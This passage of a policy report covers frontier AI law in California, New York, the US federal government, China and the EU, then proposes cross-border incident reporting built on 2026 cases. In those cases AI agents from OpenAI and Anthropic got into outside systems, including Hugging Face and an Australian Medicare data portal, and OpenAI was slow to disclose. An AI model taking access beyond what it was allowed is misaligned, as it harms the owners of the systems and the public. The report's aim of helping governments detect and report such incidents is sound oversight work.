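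The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the domestic history of the later law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and SB 53 was meant to implement their report. In its findings in SB 53, the legislature cites that group and says that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but it does not mention Seoul.

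The Seoul summit's most plausible contribution was to make safety frameworks more common among AI companies. Three companies had frameworks before the summit and twelve had them afterwards, and it is easier to call something normal practice, and to require it by law, when twelve companies do it. The summit also had a small direct effect on the EU code, which includes an instruction for companies to consider information from the network of government testing institutes that began at Seoul.

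Another explanation is that a small group of experts carried the idea from place to place. Yoshua Bengio led the scientific report that the summits commissioned, chaired one of the code's working groups and reviewed the draft of the Californian experts' report. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the code, reviewed the same draft, and Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, helped write it, according to the credits in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

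Copying between American states is much better documented. New York's legislature passed its own AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that wording from California's law replaced much of the text. New York adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million for large developers and cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. Illinois then modelled its law on both states' laws.

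The states influenced one another's laws, but those laws would probably look much the same without the Seoul summit. The summit probably spread a practice that legislators were already turning into law, and made it a little easier to justify.

### The federal government's voluntary rules

President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements in January 2025. That December he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to consider withholding funds from those states. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, responded that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was right in that an order cannot repeal a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

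On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order directing national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The order also directed them to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government would get up to 30 days with a model before its release.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. An online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, so a ban on foreign use can work as a ban on release. The department lifted the controls around 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government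 had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the newsletter Transformer, goes further, arguing that the government had created an arbitrary, post-release form of licensing and may have been punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military use of its models. That motive is unproven, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from retaliation, and companies cannot know in advance what they have to do.

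The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it but had enacted none. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

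| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

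SAFE is the only one of these proposals that could slow development itself, and the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, a period that would span several generations of models.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. A draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

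Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The Democrats will then hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A law would still need Republican votes, because ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 senators, and probably Trump's signature, because the Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

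### China's rules

China regulates AI through a series of narrow measures. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, on synthetic images and voices in January 2023, on generative AI services in August 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. Providers offering generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent banned content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. The rules do not cover research or internal use. Regulators can have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

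In effect, many chatbots in China need state clearance before release, which no American state requires. But the assessments were designed mainly around political content and social stability, so a model could pass and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. China also has no equivalent of California's duty to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

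China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the plans for 2025 replaced it with less specific work on the "healthy development" of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a short provision on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety.

### Do other countries copy EU digital law?

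The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through market power. It takes two forms. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than complying, or foreign legislators may copy the rule.

The best evidence concerns data protection. In 2012 Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, found that data privacy laws outside Europe contained, on average, about seven of ten features that set European law apart from weaker international standards. René Mahieu and colleagues (2021) tested how organisations handled requests from EU and Canadian residents to see their personal data, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Compliance improved for the Canadians too, although the regulation did not protect them. The researchers attributed this mainly to the EU's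 willingness to impose heavy fines.

These studies cannot show that a country would have had no privacy law without the EU. The EU also rewards countries whose data protection it judges adequate by letting personal data flow freely to them, and the AI Act has no such reward.

The evidence for AI is mostly forecasts. Charlotte Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that both kinds of copying were likely for parts of the Act, especially among large American companies selling high-risk systems. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk one, but its fines are far smaller. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties for developers. Companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its new multimodal Llama models.

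For frontier frameworks, the first form looks more likely. METR (2025) combined the requirements of the EU code and SB 53 in one reference document, which suggests that a developer can write a single framework for both. American customers may then benefit from European requirements even if no American legislator copies them.

### Where national law runs out

A state can act only against firms that have something within its reach, such as staff, customers, money or chips. A developer that posts a model's weights online from another country may have none of these within the state's reach, and no regulator can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

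Thresholds leave gaps even within a state's territory. SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, which leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2027, but legislators would still have to adopt them. California's fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million under the EU Act but $1 million per violation in California. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit there would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

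Rules also conflict. In June an American order on foreign access cut European customers off from models that European law allowed them to use. A developer may also have to satisfy both a public state framework and a classified federal test, with no way to check whether the two are compatible.

Governments are tempted to protect their own leading companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were hoping to catch up with American rivals. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)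 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Outside inspectors or a treaty partner might have objected earlier, but because control was purely national, Congress and journalists had to find out about the approvals themselves.

### Domestic capacity or global rules first

At the UN in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and in the Security Council Kratsios asked for domestic capacity instead of global regulation. There is a good case for a national approach, because a government that cannot test a model cannot enforce a rule about it, whoever wrote the rule. The working examples of enforceable law all come from places that already had strong regulators. Domestic laws also let governments try different methods and drop the ones that fail.

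On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, The Indian Express reported. Better Australian testing would not have stopped the agent, because an American company built it. Amodei argued more generally to the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone.

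Another reply is that the United States does not follow its own advice very closely. It will not publish its testing framework, so other governments can learn little from American practice, and its export controls determine which models their citizens may use. Without international rules, those governments would often end up under American rules, on which they have no vote.

Capacity and rules can also grow together. Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and its law gives firms a reason to train them now. A government without specialists could likewise start by requiring that developers who sell to it hand over the test results and audit summaries they already produce for California, Illinois or the EU.

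## Combining the instruments: AI incident reporting as a worked example

Most laws on frontier AI make developers describe their precautions in advance. Governments also need to hear quickly when precautions fail, even if the developer is in another country. Sending that warning across a border takes several instruments, because those that apply to companies rarely apply to foreign governments.

### Who learned of the summer 2026 incidents, and when

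During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the break-in public, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Anthropic has not named the outside organisations that its models reached.

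Australia's case is the best documented, because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending took non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency in charge, Services Australia, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials did not hear until nine days after it was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September.

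Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review also found activity at a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI judged the activity at the institute too minor to meet its own disclosure criterion. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that on 1 October the company told New South Wales about another June incident, at a service that holds records of fires in national parks. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed individual patients' records.

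The Medicare warning took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took nine to pass it upwards. A 72-hour reporting rule and a direct line to the right official would have cut the last two delays to about four days, but the warning would still have taken 58 days. Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report, so a reporting law also has to require developers to monitor their agents. OpenAI told Australians that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, the delays in sending the warning and passing it upwards now matter most.

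### What existing deadlines would have achieved

| Rule | Clock starts when | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has good reason to think so | 72 hours | State AI office |
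| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 for serious cyber breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| International Health Regulations | The government has assessed the event | 24 hours | World Health Organization |
| Nuclear early notification convention | An accident occurs that could affect another state | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA |

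California's law was in force when OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident on 12 August, but it probably did not require a report of an intrusion that exposed aggregate health statistics. The reporting duty mainly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If the duty had applied, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The EU rules would have been little help either, since the agent was an experimental model for internal use and the AI Act exempts research on unreleased systems.

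Even a report that met the Californian or European deadline would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, who had no duty to notify the Australian government. Only the health and nuclear rules require one government to warn others, directly or through an international body.

### Defining and grading an incident

All four outside briefers at the Security Council in September asked for some form of incident reporting, so the Council has already heard the need for it. The next step is to define an incident. The OECD published a definition in 2024 and a common reporting form in early 2025. A shared form makes records comparable, but a duty officer also needs to know which events warrant an immediate call, even at night.

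Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem with a seven-level scale, introduced in 1990. A simpler scale would be enough for AI, and the one below is an illustration.

| Grade | What the AI system did | Who must hear, and how soon | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke its limits but stayed inside the developer's own systems | The developer's regulator, in a yearly count | Not usually public |
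| 2 | Tried to get past an outsider's access controls and failed | The owner of the system, within 15 days | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 3 | Took non-public information or changed an outsider's system | The owner and both governments, within 72 hours | Medicare portal, Hugging Face |
| 4 | Endangered lives, essential services or military command | Both governments, at once by telephone | None known |

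The second grade covers near misses, which companies can now choose whether to disclose. The developer would have to assign the initial grade, since nobody else has the facts, and it would be tempted to grade low. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. The duty to warn should therefore start with the first reasonable suspicion, and a regulator should be able to change the grade later.

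OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to investigate and give Australia a full account. A two-part report would address that concern. The developer would first report only what it knows, then send a fuller report within, say, 30 days. European data protection law already lets companies report a breach in stages.

Waiting for an ISO standard would take too long, so governments could start with the OECD's wording and have the network of testing institutes try the scale on past incidents. If two institutes grade the same incident differently, the wording needs revising before it goes into a statute.

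### Obliging companies to report

Australia is the furthest along of the governments responding directly to the summer's incidents. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another asks it to look at protecting developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The government plans a bill in 2027 and a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, but it has not settled the reporting deadline. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

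The review also asked officials to explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants criminal liability for the people in charge, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. He may be right about fines, but a manager who risks prosecution has a reason not to report an incident. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days have usually escaped a penalty for it. As a compromise, an AI law could similarly protect prompt, honest reports while punishing late ones, concealment and recklessness.

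The statute should require the developer to tell the foreign victim directly as well as its own regulator. Procurement contracts could impose the same duty, but only on developers that sell to the government.

### Reaching the right person in another government

Governments could add an AI duty officer to the directory they already keep for cyber incidents, without needing a new treaty. The Australian emails show why the entry should be a person or a staffed desk. Because contact details go out of date, the directory's organisers should call every number twice a year, at night and without warning, and publish the share of calls answered.

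The United States and China are trying to set up their own channel for AI incidents. Their leaders discussed an AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After the Washington summit that week, the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for such incidents and would hold another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

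Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In that account, he reported no progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

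Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Domestic reporting is the main practical obstacle. The United States has state laws but no general federal duty to report, so an American official using the channel might know only what companies chose to tell Washington. China has required network operators to report larger cyber incidents within hours since November 2025, but those rules cover incidents on the operators' own networks.

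Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would not have triggered a call under that threshold. A high threshold is defensible for a hotline between two nuclear powers, because officials would learn to ignore frequent minor alerts. But a government can mistake even a modest intrusion by a runaway agent for espionage. A lower threshold for agents that get into government systems would reduce that risk, and technical staff could handle those calls without involving ministers.

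Triolo thinks such a channel could stay useful when relations are tense. One reason for doubt is that China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. A line that technicians use every month for minor matters might be more reliable than one that ministers use only in a crisis, because answering would be routine.

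### What two notification treaties achieved

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. If an accident may affect other states, the convention requires the government to tell them what happened, when and where. Each government must also keep a contact point open around the clock.

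Chernobyl only partly explains how quickly the convention was drafted. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, so the experts who met in the summer of 1986 could work from them and finished a draft in four weeks. The convention also required little of governments. It did not limit reactors or create inspections, and it left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

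Compliance has been uneven. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to Russia's southern Urals, most likely to a reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident and no government notified anyone. The levels were harmless in the rest of Europe, so a state could argue that the duty never applied. Japan reported on Fukushima from the first day, yet South Korea complained in April 2011 that it had no warning before contaminated water went into the sea.

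The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and took their present form in 2005, have a better threshold for reporting. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. That period begins only after the assessment, which may take up to 48 hours under the regulations. Officials can also put off recognising that there is anything to assess.

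Before the present rules, China took about three months to report the outbreak that became known as SARS in 2003. On 31 December 2019, the WHO found the first notice about Covid-19 on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January, although the regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. Across all outbreaks, Emily Chan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the time between an outbreak's start and its discovery had roughly halved since 1996. Most of that period came before the 24-hour rule took effect in 2007, so better laboratories and the internet probably explain more of the improvement.

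The regulations' worst weakness is that governments can be penalised for obeying them. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the United States and the EU had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. An AI treaty would face a similar problem, because a country that reports an incident exposes its leading company to lawsuits, bans and embarrassment. Parties could promise not to restrict a reported product for a short period, such as 14 days, unless it posed an immediate danger.

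AI also lacks the outside detection that made it impossible to keep Chernobyl secret. Swedish instruments detected the radiation without Soviet help, but Australia did not notice the intrusion into its own portal. Hugging Face did notice, so victims with good security can fill part of this gap. A treaty should let them report directly to an international contact point, just as the health regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports.

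### A calendar, and where it could stall

The dates below are estimates for a group of willing governments that starts now.

| Step | Instrument | Realistic date | Likeliest way to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the problem | Security Council briefing | Done in September 2026 | Repeating it instead of moving on |
| Exchange contacts and test them | Informal agreement among states | Spring 2027 | Ministries list an inbox that nobody watches |
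| Agree a working definition and scale | OECD and testing institutes, later ISO | Trial version in late 2027; standard around 2030 | Companies hold out for a narrow definition |
| Oblige companies to report | National law | New York in January 2027; Australia probably 2028 | A change of government, or a federal law that overrides the states |
| Open the US–China line | Bilateral arrangement | A first test during 2027 | A dispute over chips or Taiwan |
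| Require governments to warn each other | Treaty | 2029 at the earliest without a disaster | Exemptions for military systems, then slow ratification |

The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, is a good place to present the contact list, because most governments will be there. A treaty conference should wait until several countries have run reporting laws for a year or so, but drafting should start now. If a serious incident makes governments willing to sign, they will probably use whatever text exists, as they did in 1986.

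The United States is the main obstacle, because most of the companies with incidents to report are American and its government opposes global rules. However, it has accepted the idea of a private arrangement with China, and a duty to give notice of incidents would not restrict anyone's research. Other governments could offer the United States the same terms bilaterally. Australia, an ally with an obvious grievance, would be a natural first partner.

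### Putting the law first and the meeting last

A convener could also start with the law and hold the meeting last. Australia went from a late email to a planned law within two months without needing the Security Council to name the problem. Laws also produce evidence for the other steps. A year of reports to California and New York would show which definitions are too broad and which miss intrusions like the one in June, and a standards committee could work from that record instead of hypothetical cases.

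However, early laws may use incompatible definitions, and legislators dislike reopening a statute. The American states have mostly avoided the problem by copying each other. Leaving the definition to a regulation, which officials can amend, would reduce the risk.

It is better to start with law here. The summer's incidents did more to get ministers' attention than any briefing could, and voluntary disclosure has already failed in one well-documented case. The purpose of a later Council meeting would then be to make governments report publicly on what they have done. France could ask for that meeting in September 2027, a year after its own, but another member would have to convene it if France did not hold the presidency.

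### The 12-month review

In September 2027 the convener should apply the influence test to the September 2026 meeting. Some answers will depend on records that someone has to start keeping now.

For the first check, the convener should look for a published definition, a working contact list or a law that refers to either. An announcement that states are still discussing a channel should not count.

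For the second, the baseline is the Australian case, in which OpenAI gave its first notice 29 days after recording the incident, and the notice took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. The convener should collect the same two figures for every known incident since, along with how the government found out. A median of three days from discovery to notice would be a real improvement. The convener should report that median alongside the number of incidents that a victim or journalist disclosed before the developer did, because companies might report quickly only when they expect exposure. A rise in reports may reflect better disclosure rather than more dangerous systems.

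On the third check, little of what has happened so far can be credited to the meeting. California and New York had already set their reporting deadlines. The United States had proposed the notification system to China three days before the Council met. Australia ordered its review after OpenAI's email. The meeting could still be credited with a step traceable to it, such as a government naming an AI contact because its minister had promised one there. The convener should ask the 15 members for dated examples and check each against earlier plans.

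If no developer has reported anything by then, the convener should ask the testing institutes to examine the definition and the developers' monitoring logs before concluding that there was nothing to report.
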